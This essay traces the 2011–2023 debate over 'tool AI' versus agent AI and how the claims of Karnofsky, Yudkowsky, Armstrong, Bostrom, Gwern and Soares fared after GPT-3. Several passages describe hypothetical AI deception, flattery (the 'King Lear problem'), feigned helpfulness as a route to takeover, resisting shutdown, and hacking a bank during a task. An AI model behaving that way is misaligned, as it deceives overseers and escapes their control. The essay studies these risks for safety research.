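# How the early advocates and critics of tool AI judged their predictions after GPT-3

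## What was claimed about tool AI between 2012 and 2016

Tool AI is a proposed kind of AI that computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. Writers on AI safety contrast it with agent AI, which chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. Most early arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe were about agents: a very capable system whose goal differs slightly from what people want could do great harm in reaching that goal, and people might be unable to stop it. Those arguments might not apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work a person can, if it arrived as a tool.

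Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in 2011 and 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen disputed it over the following four years, when nobody had a general system to test it on. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a program that could write, translate and answer questions without special training for each task, and people on both sides revisited their claims. Their verdicts differ a good deal, partly because Karnofsky had made several claims, and some could be right while others were wrong.

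### A phone call and Google Maps

Karnofsky came to the subject because donors kept asking GiveWell, where he worked, to evaluate the Singularity Institute. At this charity (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky and others worked on "Friendliness theory", the problem of how to give a powerful AI a utility function, a formal score over outcomes, that it could maximise without disaster. On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed this by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange, with six weeks of emails that followed it, as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Karnofsky asked why, if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after various actions, its designers could not have it report the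 result and do nothing more.

In one of the emails he sketched the program. It turns the user's request into a scoring function U. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data D, scores the outcome, and keeps the best action so far. Writing f for the prediction step, the program finds

best action = the action *a* with the highest U(f(*a*, D))

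and its last line reports that action to the user. Only f, he thought, needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He expected engineers to get it by working out how people make predictions and running the same procedure on better hardware.

Tallinn was worried about f, the prediction step. He said that because they had defined the machine as a general intelligence, this step now hid every problem. He also pointed out that the program could easily be turned into an agent, since a short "master" program could repeatedly ask it for the best next step and carry out each answer. And if rival groups each had such a machine, they would be under pressure to cut the time it spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky granted that the conversion was probably easy and that the pressure would exist, but he did not think the pressure very relevant, because the first owner of such a tool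 could already use it to gain a decisive advantage. He still considered the tool enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

By the end of their conversation, Tallinn put the chance that the first general AI would be a tool AI, have no side effects and never be used to build another kind of AI at under 10%, and probably under 1%. Karnofsky thought this was much more likely, but he also said there was a very strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in fifty years.

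The public version came a year later, when Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted the essay on LessWrong, whose *Tool AI* page dates it to 11 May 2012. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He argued that one could fit a utility function to this behaviour after the fact, as one could to any behaviour, but that no single quantity drives the whole program, including its display, so nothing would drive it to deceive anyone.

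He then generalised the example into two sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. In both, the first step is to calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that would score well, while the agent executes A.

### Four claims in one essay

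The **default claim** is a forecast. Karnofsky wrote that a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all software to date can run as a tool and usually does. He listed Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka and IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by itself but could as easily display its candidate answers with a score beside each. In the emails he had already placed the burden of proof on those who thought general AI must work differently. His forecast depends on both what engineers can build and what people choose to use. If the world were full of agents that their owners could switch to giving advice, he would be right that software can run as a tool but wrong that it usually does.

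The **separability claim** is that working out the best action can be separated from carrying it out. Karnofsky thought, though he said he was not highly confident, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before executing any. If programmers can find those steps in the code, they can leave out the execution. This assumes that programmers wrote the steps. Karnofsky acknowledged that some routes to general AI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode, but he replied that most such routes would also rule out Friendliness theory.

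The **no-motive claim** was that a tool has no motive to deceive its users. He called it a "category error" to describe a tool, in his sense, as wanting something. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception in how it displayed its results. He distinguished tools from oracles, which are systems restricted to answering questions. The discussions he had seen treated an oracle either as a hostile agent locked in a box or as a system with a utility function carefully built to make it want to answer helpfully, and his tool was neither. The distinction was fairly new to him, since a year earlier he had told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps program as a form of oracle.

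The **usefulness claim** was the one that mattered to donors. Karnofsky argued that a general tool could help enough with the problem of Friendly AI to make earlier theory on it unnecessary. He thought people could examine the tool's reasoning without fear of being misled, and could use it to test a utility function by experiment before putting that function into any agent. For comparison, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute launched an agent that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked.

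He also answered objections he had heard in conversation. One was that general AI would come from a program rewriting itself and would therefore end up as an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Another was that a tool must act in order to gather data. He replied that a tool takes its data set, D, as given and can recommend that people collect more. Some had also told him that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He answered that such people would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would hardly slow down to apply Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security against reckless builders. This reply disputes whether the institute's work would help if people built agents, but not whether they would build them, which leaves the default claim more open to challenge than its confident wording suggests.

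### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft, and he listed the argument about tools among the complaints that he considered incorrect but that the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Others began answering it at once. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that gave this part of the essay its own thread, several commenters briefly made the economic point that driverless cars, autopilots and trading programs act for themselves because acting is quicker, and that tools would come to do the same. Another commenter questioned f, asking whether the program predicts the result of an action by assuming that people carry it out or only that the program prints it, since the two assumptions can give different answers.

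Five days after the essay appeared, Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, criticised the step in which the tool reports to the user. He assumed a superintelligent machine with no aims beyond the request. Asked to prevent human suffering, an agent might kill everyone, while a tool would list that option alongside "cure all diseases", and people would choose the cure. Armstrong objected that real plans are not labelled so clearly. They consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm or writing to a certain politician, and nobody can tell from the steps what the result will be. The user has to judge the plan by its summary, so the outcome depends on the rule for what makes a summary good. Suppose the rule is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good. Then a plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as a cure, would score highly, because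 nobody would object afterwards. The rule for summaries therefore has the same role as the agent's utility function and can go wrong in the same ways.

Armstrong's second argument does not depend on the machine wanting to deceive anyone. A plan that would horrify people halfway through does not reach its goal, because they stop it. A search for plans that work will therefore favour those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. The user ends up misled because of how the search selects plans, even if the no-motive claim is true. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much", and that oracles were the better line of research. The argument is strong if one grants its premise that a machine can plan for the whole world and foresee how people will react to its report. Google Maps does not do this and neither did GPT-3, so the arrival of GPT-3 could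 neither refute Armstrong nor fully confirm his argument.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), posted on 12 June, was the institute's main answer. Yudkowsky thought the proposal sounded simple only because Karnofsky had stated it in English. Google Maps does not check every route, he argued, and a planner for general problems could not check every plan. It would have to use shortcuts, and its recommendations would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the score. Copying how humans make predictions would not be enough either. People learned to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves by inventing a new algorithm and running it on a computer cluster, so a machine meant to plan better than humanity would also have to be capable of original research.

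Yudkowsky argued that it would also be hard to make a tool AI explain its recommendations. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If its makers want explanations that people can understand, the machine must model the listener and choose its words by their effect, which means it is optimising over somebody's beliefs. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it reports that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient then kills himself, which meets his request because it ends the disease at no expense.

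He had plainer evidence against the claim that software is built as a tool by default. Computers reallocate their memory without anyone's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with and forget the rest. Tool AI also had not seemed the obvious design to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or other founders of the field.

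This reply was more modest than later readers may remember. Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's summary that tool AI is "not obviously the way AGI should or will be developed" and that building it is not trivial. In the comments, he said that a planner whose thoughts people could read would be hard to build but not unthinkable. A useful tool AI would not contradict any of these claims, though one that proved easy to make safe would come closer to doing so.

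In the same thread, Karnofsky proposed to discuss AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. He suggested a program that would compute the policy AIXI would follow, print it, and answer questions about its effects by fixed rules that serve no utility function. People would then adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI tries out every possible program as a hypothesis about its inputs, so nothing inside it has to match a human concept. He added that no simple rule can answer "what will the effects be?", because every plan has countless effects and the answer must pick out those that people care about. A plan to free up storage space, for example, might overwrite everyone's music. Karnofsky answered that normal software development had dealt with such difficulties many times. Much of the disagreement is about whether general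 AI will resemble the software of 2012 closely enough for that software's record to count as evidence.

Muehlhauser followed with his own long reply on 10 July 2012. He and Yudkowsky held that comparing tool AI with other designs was part of Friendly AI researchers' job.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, added the **hidden-planning claim** in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a tool able to solve very hard problems needs a powerful internal search, which may behave like an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* paraphrases the danger as the tool's internal planners discovering harmful instrumental drives while working out how to plan, and acting on them. Other writers call these drives convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any final goal. Unlike the harm in Armstrong's scenario,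 which comes after somebody approves a plan, this harm can come before there is any plan to approve, so leaving out the "execute" line does not help. Bostrom tied the danger to a sufficiently high level of ability but gave no figure for that level.

Gwern made firmer predictions in 2016. His **competition claim** was that users would prefer agents to tools because keeping people in the loop is slow and costly. His **intelligence claim** was that agents would also learn and infer better than tools, because choosing what to compute and which data to examine is itself a kind of action.

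### What GPT-3 was, and what people built from it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Training consisted of having the model predict each next token and adjusting the numbers to make the real one more probable. The model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. GPT-3 surprised people because it could often do a new task when given a few examples at the start of the text.

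Neither of Karnofsky's instruction sets describes this. Training maximises the probability of the real next token, but the finished program contains no programmer-written list of actions and no line marked "execute" that somebody could delete. In 2011, Karnofsky had expected engineers to work out how people predict things and then code it. Instead, they trained a network and could not directly tell how it arrived at its output.

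The original GPT-3 was a **base model**, trained only to predict text. An **assistant model** is a base model with further training to follow instructions. Usually, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank answers the model produces itself. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and more training makes the model more likely to give answers that would rank highly. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. A **language model agent** is a model, usually an assistant, that runs in a loop with other software, an arrangement similar to Tallinn's "master" program of 2011. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

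If a user asks a base model to book a weekend in Lisbon in May for under 500 euros, the model continues the text. It may write a travel agent's reply with invented flights, or three more requests of the same kind, as if the page were a forum. It does not book anything, so the example is poor evidence for the claim that tool AI would be useful. Nothing in its training rewarded getting anybody to Lisbon, which fits the claim that tool AI has no motives. But the model will just as readily continue a story about a swindling travel agent in the swindler's words, and Karnofsky's categories do not settle whether a program that can write such a character has no motives or has borrowed the character's.

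The assistant model suggests flights and a hotel and leaves the booking to the user. Of the three, it looks most like Google Maps, and someone who considered only chatbots would probably conclude that Karnofsky was right about the default claim. The resemblance is weaker internally, because Google Maps scores routes by a rule its engineers chose. If the user asks the assistant why it picked that hotel, it generates more text, which may or may not describe how it made the choice. Its training also rewarded answers that people rate highly, and Armstrong had warned in 2012 against judging a machine's answers by how people react to them. This removes the simple reason for being sure that the assistant has no goal of pleasing people, but it doesn't show that the assistant has one.

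Given a browser and a payment card, the same model can search, compare prices, fill in the forms and pay. That makes it an agent AI by any definition, and if customers prefer it, that supports the competition claim. Support for the separability claim is mixed. The owner can require approval before the card is charged, or remove the browser and be left with an assistant, much as Karnofsky said. But the agent finds the cheap flight by opening pages and trying dates, so much of the calculation consists of actions, and the data set D is never fixed.

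## Karnofsky: doubts in 2016 and the argument with Soares in 2023

Karnofsky had retreated from much of his case for tool AI by 2016, four years before GPT-3, so his change of mind was not a response to language models that could chat. On 6 September of that year, he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on the risks of advanced AI. He told the longer history in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By then he was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had grown out of GiveWell, and his change of mind affected where its money went.

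### The experts who never mentioned tools

Karnofsky first heard the Singularity Institute's ideas in 2007. He did not understand why its people assumed that future AI would be an agent, but until about mid-2011 he did not think this disagreement was important. It mattered more to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute. He believed that important topics tend to attract experts, and reasoned that if computer scientists were ignoring this one, they probably had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state.

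He then looked for the counterargument. As he recalled, none of the institute's supporters could explain well to him why AI was likely to be an agent, while friends of his in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool intuitive. He came to think the distinction between tools and agents was a very strong candidate for the experts' unspoken reason. His 2012 essay was therefore partly a guess about what other people thought.

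Karnofsky gave up this guess over about three years. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete grounds for dismissing them. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, only clearer. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher using an argument like his own about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety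 in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finally convinced him that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so there had been no hidden expert case to discover.

Open Philanthropy's document presents this finding as the most important factor in Karnofsky's change of mind. It shows that he had wrongly explained experts' silence, but it has much less bearing on whether advanced AI will be a tool. Karnofsky also thought the distinction was less likely to be important at all, because researchers were not using it. That inference looks weak. He says most of these people had barely considered the subject, so they would have missed good arguments about it as well as bad ones. The inference is stronger for the researchers who read Bostrom and criticized him, because a critic looking for a quick way to dismiss the book would have found the tool idea useful.

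### Reinforcement learning and opaque networks

Karnofsky also gave technical reasons. One was reinforcement learning, which trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A program that learns a video game this way presses the right buttons but doesn't list possible moves and explain each one, so turning it into an adviser would take extra work. In 2012 Karnofsky had pictured an agent as a tool plus one extra step. Now he wrote that within reinforcement learning it may be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. This counts directly against his claim that general AI would by default be a tool.

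His other technical reason was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to him to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answer. In 2012 he had guessed that people could generally achieve such transparency. That guess supported his separability claim, which is easiest to believe if somebody can find the calculation in the code and leave out the execution. It also supported his usefulness claim, which assumed that people could check the tool's reasoning.

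Karnofsky said he had been aware of both possibilities earlier but had intuitively felt that they were unlikely. He cited no experiment that changed his mind, only what he had learned about the two methods and the growing excitement about them. This is thin evidence by the standards of his 2012 essay, where he had asked the institute for much more. He added in brackets that he was not ruling out the tool approach, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

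In 2016 Karnofsky conceded that the default claim was much less secure than he had thought, and that people might not be able to read a tool's reasoning. His account of the change does not address the no-motive claim, so someone could accept everything he wrote that year and still hold that a tool, if people managed to build one, would have no reason to deceive them.

Karnofsky was more reluctant to say that he had been "mistaken". By this he meant roughly that he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, or that he had kept his views out of stubbornness, a dislike of low-status company or a failure to understand the other side's logic. He knew of no good way to judge this, but he did not feel he had been mistaken in this sense, because he had discussed the arguments at length with their defenders and had needed new evidence to change his mind. He acknowledged that some people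 had educated themselves better with comparable effort and had rationally disagreed with him. He also thought it quite possible that his new views were as flawed as his old ones.

GPT-3 made half of Karnofsky's technical case look premature. It was trained without reinforcement learning and produced only text for a person to read. If he had kept the default claim for four more years, he could have cited GPT-3 as evidence that the most general AI system yet built was not an agent. His point about transparency held up better, because GPT-3's reasoning was just as hard to read. Reinforcement learning also soon returned, in the training on human ratings that produces assistant models. If he gave up the default claim too early in 2016, he was early by a few years at most.

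### What he said after GPT-3

Karnofsky does not appear to have claimed that language models proved him right. He may have said so in passing, since he has written a great deal about AI since 2020, mostly on his blog *Cold Takes*, and given interviews lasting several hours. But his statements on record suggest that he thought otherwise.

Wiblin and Harris (2023) published a long interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, on 31 July 2023. They recorded it a few months into Karnofsky's leave of absence from Open Philanthropy, which he had taken to explore working directly on AI safety. He acknowledged that his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was a conflict of interest, and he joined the company himself in 2025. He said he had believed since at least 2017 in "the bitter lesson", the researcher Rich Sutton's observation that simple AI designs with more data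 and computing power keep outperforming clever ones. Karnofsky credited much of this view to Dario Amodei. In 2011 he had expected engineers to copy the way people make predictions, but by 2023 he expected that a very simple program, made big enough, would eventually do whatever people can do.

A program like that has no separate steps for an engineer to inspect, and Karnofsky had become correspondingly unsure about its motives. In 2012 he had denied that a tool could want anything. In 2023 he told Wiblin that developers were building powerful systems without much insight into whether the systems had goals, or what they would be. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because his 2012 claim covered only tools in his own sense, but he no longer expected the systems people actually build to be tools in that sense.

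He was just as unsure about what training on human ratings produces. A model that people reward for good answers might come to do what they want, or what they would want if they knew all the facts. It might also learn to trick them into thinking it had done what they wanted, or pursue some unrelated goal and behave well as a means to it. Karnofsky said that nobody knew which of these would result, and he found people overconfident on both sides. He called one version of the difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him best. Those daughters act lovingly while he has power and stop once they have it, so he cannot distinguish them from a sincere daughter by any test he gives while he keeps his power.

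He took this further in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to do nothing except be as helpful, honest and harmless as possible, because people would then put it in charge of more and more things. If he is right, the good behavior of ChatGPT and its rivals is weak evidence for the no-motive claim, and he could hardly cite it as vindication.

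### Having AI do the alignment research

Karnofsky made a later version of the usefulness claim in 2023, when he and Wiblin discussed a plan that some people call getting the AIs to do our alignment homework. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and is roughly what the institute had called Friendliness theory. Once AI systems are about as capable as people, developers would set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. In a few months they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research, and Karnofsky thought nobody could rule out that this would be enough.

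In 2023, as in 2012, Karnofsky proposed building an AI that is safe enough to use and letting it help make later ones safe, but his reasons for trusting the helper had changed. His 2012 tool had no motives, and people could check its reasoning. The helpers he described in 2023 might have goals of their own, and he relied on a mixture of luck and modest precautions to get useful work from them. Training on human feedback might happen to produce systems that do what people meant, or systems that would take over if they could but cooperate because they are too weak. He thought either would be good enough for a while, and that developers could improve the odds by taking care not to reward bad behaviour by accident. For example, if someone tells an AI to make money and praises it without noticing that it broke into a bank's computers, the praise trains it to break into computers.

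Wiblin and Harris quote Karnofsky as saying of the plan, "In some ways, I hate this idea", because it puts off the problem until the world is changing too fast for anyone to think. Wiblin summed up the objection as asking untrusted agents to make themselves trustworthy. Karnofsky agreed with the objection but said the plan might work anyway. In 2012 he could have answered that his tool was not an agent, so the question of trust did not arise.

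Karnofsky's practical advice changed too. In 2012 he used the usefulness claim to argue against funding theoretical safety work in advance, because a general tool would make it unnecessary. In 2023 he listed alignment research as one of four things worth doing before such systems arrive, along with standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. The last resembles the security against reckless builders that he had recommended in 2012. He also no longer thought safe helpers would be enough, since other people would build dangerous systems and somebody would have to stop them.

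He still supported the plan in 2025. 80,000 Hours listed training AIs to work as alignment researchers among the projects that excited him, and summarised him as giving roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity stays reckless. He expected that a few months with AI of about human level could yield millions of person-years of work. It is hard to judge how far this supports the usefulness claim. His prediction that AI would help with its own safety has become a plan that he and others take seriously, but the plan lacks the 2012 argument for trusting that help, and now depends heavily on whether capable AI helpers stay harmless for long enough.

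### The imagined copy of Alice

Karnofsky had already argued about this with Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. In late 2022 Soares read drafts of Karnofsky's blog series on AI risk and told him that they left out one of the main difficulties. They debated it over Slack. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), published in March 2023, sets out both positions, and Soares reviewed the whole text. They probably spent longer on the summary than on the argument, so it is a better record of what each side believed than most such summaries.

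Karnofsky and Soares began by agreeing that a dangerous AI must be powerful enough to disempower humanity, aim at convergent instrumental subgoals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and lack restraint. Karnofsky defined restraint loosely, as reliably avoiding "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. He meant this as a low bar, which an AI could meet without fully sharing human values or letting people turn it off in every bizarre hypothetical situation. He admitted that he could not state a simple rule for which actions count. For example, making a chemical that is both poisonous and useful might be fine in one setting and appalling in another.

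They also agreed that one obvious way to train a powerful AI would go badly. If developers push a system to do creative things that no human can do, and reward it for results, they push it towards instrumental subgoals while teaching it to avoid only the misbehaviour that its overseers can notice and punish. That training stops protecting people once the system is powerful enough to escape punishment. They disagreed about whether a gentler kind of training could produce an AI that is very useful for research without the same problems. Soares saw a deep tension between these two aims that most people were not facing, though he did not call it impossible to resolve.

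To make the question concrete, Karnofsky proposed a training process that he considered simple and relatively safe. Developers would train a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text. He assumed that at some point it would be able to stand in for the best alignment researchers well enough to solve most of the problem by itself. Developers would then use a very small amount of reinforcement learning, something like ten episodes, to train it for a single task: acting exactly as one particular researcher, called Alice in the write-up, would. The small amount matters because the aim is pure imitation and developers never reward the model for surprising results.

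Karnofsky offered this as a test case, not a realistic plan. If such a process had a 20% chance or better of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would expect some more realistic methods to have a fair chance too, and the world might get lucky. If the chance was 10% or lower, he would conclude that the field could not rely on luck and needed a breakthrough, for example in understanding what goes on inside neural networks. His reason for optimism was that Alice herself is safe. She pursues some instrumental subgoals, as any competent person does, but she does not release bioweapons. He and Soares both accepted that a fully faithful imitation of her would also be safe.

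### Why Soares expected the copy to be dangerous

Soares argues that early in training the model predicts Alice badly, and that it improves by learning shallow facts, for example that her favourite colour is blue, or that after examining one neuron in a network she moves on to the next. Once such facts run out, the model can improve further only by predicting what Alice does in situations that nobody has been in before, such as when she has decoded every neuron and must work out how they fit together. Her plan gives no useful guidance at that stage, so the model cannot predict her just by copying it.

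At such moments, Soares argued, the model either fails or acquires something more general. If it fails, it would act aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing pages about what Alice has done without getting closer to her next step. If it succeeds, he thought, it does so by learning Alice's own habits of asking what she is trying to achieve, gathering knowledge that will be useful whatever happens next, and finding and removing obstacles. These habits are small-scale instrumental subgoals. They help with almost any purpose, and the training text is full of people pursuing them, so many parts of the training would strengthen them.

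Soares was particularly worried about reflection. Suppose Alice sets out to label every neuron in a network, discovers that many respond to a dozen unrelated things, and realises that she only wanted the labels to predict how the network would behave. She drops the labels and looks for another way to predict it. This is good research, but it also slightly changes her aim. Soares thought that an AI doing original work would have to make such changes constantly, and that adjusting a research agenda to fit one's larger goals is hard to separate from adjusting those goals. Nobody has a specific reason to expect that an AI which works out what it "really wants" will settle on what people would like it to want. He also thought developers couldn't just switch the habit off, because it is part of how the AI gets beyond its training.

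He also argued that restraint is much harder to learn. Training text is full of people using instrumental subgoals, but it contains far fewer examples that show what restraint requires in strange circumstances. Alice's good behaviour is also consistent with wrong explanations of it. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she would not murder passers-by for their money, because that would be a poor way to achieve her goal. A model that attributes almost any long-term goal to Alice will therefore predict her everyday conduct well enough that training will not correct the model.

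Soares also argued that an AI that pursues power or knowledge clumsily can notice that it is not getting any and adjust, but one that has learned a slightly wrong version of restraint gets no such signal. Restraint also gets in the way of nearly every other goal, so a capable AI has a reason to look for actions that only technically comply with what it learned. Soares therefore expected a long stretch of training in which the model is dangerous but not yet restrained, and he was about 85% confident of this. He was even more pessimistic about AI overall, which he said was because he saw many other ways for things to go wrong.

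The claim that original research takes habits like Alice's is plausible, and researchers will recognise the description. It is harder to show that a model that has learned to predict a woman who removes obstacles to her research will start removing obstacles to goals of its own. Soares's explanation is that reflection causes this change, because a long chain of revisions leads the model away from anything it saw Alice do. That explanation is much weaker if useful research needs only a little reflection, and Karnofsky challenged Soares on this point.

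### Why Karnofsky thought it much less likely

Karnofsky accepted that all this could happen, but he mainly doubted that research ability has to be so broad. He could imagine an AI that is dumb in many ways, and not especially reflective, doing alignment research of more or less any quality. Such an AI would never encounter the exotic situations where its restraint might fail. He also thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to produce restraint, since he asked only that the AI not do egregiously awful things. But he suspected that the disagreement about breadth mattered more. If Soares was right that research requires a lot of reflection, Karnofsky said, he would find robust restraint much less plausible too.

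Karnofsky's reasons were partly about whose judgment he trusted. He did not trust Soares to have thought the question through as well as Soares believed he had. He had touched on it with several machine learning researchers, including Paul Christiano, and thought that they understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He called this a huge judgment call and said he would be very unsurprised to learn that they had not understood the intuition after all. He had also taken experts' apparent views as a guide in 2012, but had then inferred their reasons from their silence, whereas this time he had talked to them.

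Soares could not fully show where his 85% came from. He described a game in which one player names a way the trained AI would go wrong once people used it, the other points to a situation in the training data where that would have been corrected, and the first responds with a subtler failure. Soares had in effect played both sides many times in his head, and the pessimist kept winning. He conceded that this was probably a frustrating answer, and that the game is hard to score because all the moves are made up. Karnofsky thought someone who went into much more detail than he had might reach about 70% confidence in Soares's view, but he did not adopt that figure himself.

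After the exchange, Karnofsky found the argument a lot more reasonable than the ones it replaced in his thinking, which relied on theorems about coherent preferences. He now thought it described a plausible way that alignment could turn out to be very hard, even with training that looked harmless. He was not sure that his overall estimate of the danger had changed.

### What would change their minds

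Karnofsky wrote down the evidence that he thought should shift each of their views. He thought Soares should update if AI systems do really useful alignment research while still being trained roughly as they were in 2023, with text prediction followed by some learning from human ratings. At least some of these systems would also have to still seem silly in important ways or show few signs of reflecting on their goals, and everyone would have to still be alive. For usefulness, he proposed that an AI be in some sense the top contributor to a paper about as good as the 20th percentile of a list he gave, which included work from Anthropic and from the safety group Redwood Research. Many similar-looking papers would not count, because the work would have to show the AI grappling with the problem and going beyond what people already know.

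Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AI were regularly the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but nothing comparable appeared in alignment. That would suggest that alignment research needs something that other science does not, or that AI can do it only if it also has the dangerous habits. He could not think of a similar test for restraint, because the failures Soares predicts arise only in situations that developers have not yet met.

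Soares commented on these tests without proposing his own. He could imagine clear signals of this general kind but was less optimistic about getting one, because many people had high hopes for alignment work that he considered obviously hopeless. This is a serious weakness in the test, as Karnofsky acknowledged, because if an AI writes a paper that he admires and Soares does not, both will think events have supported them, or at least not counted against them.

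Changes in training have made the test harder to apply. In a later review that appears with *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a reader notes that Karnofsky assumed only a small amount of reinforcement learning, and suggests that reinforcement learning seemed less important then than it did after the success of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The more developers rely on reinforcement learning and reward results, the closer they come to the kind of training that both men already agreed was dangerous. Good research from a system trained that way would still surprise Soares if the system stayed harmless. But it would not show that Karnofsky's gentler method works, and Soares could fairly say that it fell outside the terms of the test.

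### How much of this is the 2012 dispute

Karnofsky's write-up never mentions the distinction between tools and agents, and it leaves out parts of the old dispute. Neither he nor Soares argues about whether software is normally advisory, or proposes printing the plan and letting a person decide, which had been the point of the Google Maps example. The imagined copy of Alice would not count as a tool under Karnofsky's old definition anyway, because it takes one research step after another by itself.

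The remaining question is whether an AI can do useful thinking without dangerously pursuing goals. In 2012 Karnofsky wanted to separate calculation from execution, and in 2023 he wanted to separate the ability to do research from a general tendency to pursue goals. The later claim is related to the separability claim but weaker, because the ability and the tendency would be in the same network and no one knows how to remove one of them. He was betting that training would happen to produce the research ability without much of the tendency to pursue goals.

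Soares's position is closest to Bostrom's hidden-planning claim about agent-like search inside a tool. Both hold that the danger comes from how the system thinks, so a rule against acting on its conclusions would not remove it. Soares added an account of how this might come about through learning, covering which habits a model picks up first and why training corrects some errors and leaves others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about what a powerful planner would have to be like, however it was built. The 2023 dispute is therefore partly new. It is also easier to test than the old one, because the two sides expect different things from systems that people may actually train. Soares later developed the connection between ability and wanting in a separate essay.

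Karnofsky's position had also become harder to defend in one respect. Better route-finding doesn't make Google Maps any less safe, but the reviewer points out that improving a copy of Alice might. Karnofsky's hope seems to depend on an imperfect copy that can do her research but lacks the reflection that goes with it in a person. The copy may be useless if it is poor and unsafe if it is very good, and the reviewer doubts that there is necessarily a level in between at which it is both useful and safe.

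## Gwern: the claim that agents would win, checked against language models

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that agents might be easier to build than tools. Gwern went further in an essay that year, arguing that agents would beat tools both in the market (his competition claim) and at learning (his intelligence claim). He has added to the essay since GPT-3 appeared and defended it in online discussions, so there is a fairly clear record of how he thinks its argument has held up.

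### What a human in the loop costs

The competition claim rests partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. Suppose a machine's work takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and a person's review takes up the rest. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

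Gwern gives the example of a trading firm where a person's check accounts for half the delay in each decision. Making the machine ten times faster gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the firm's speed. (He slips slightly in another example, where he says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The right figure is 11%, because the same work now takes 90% of the time.)

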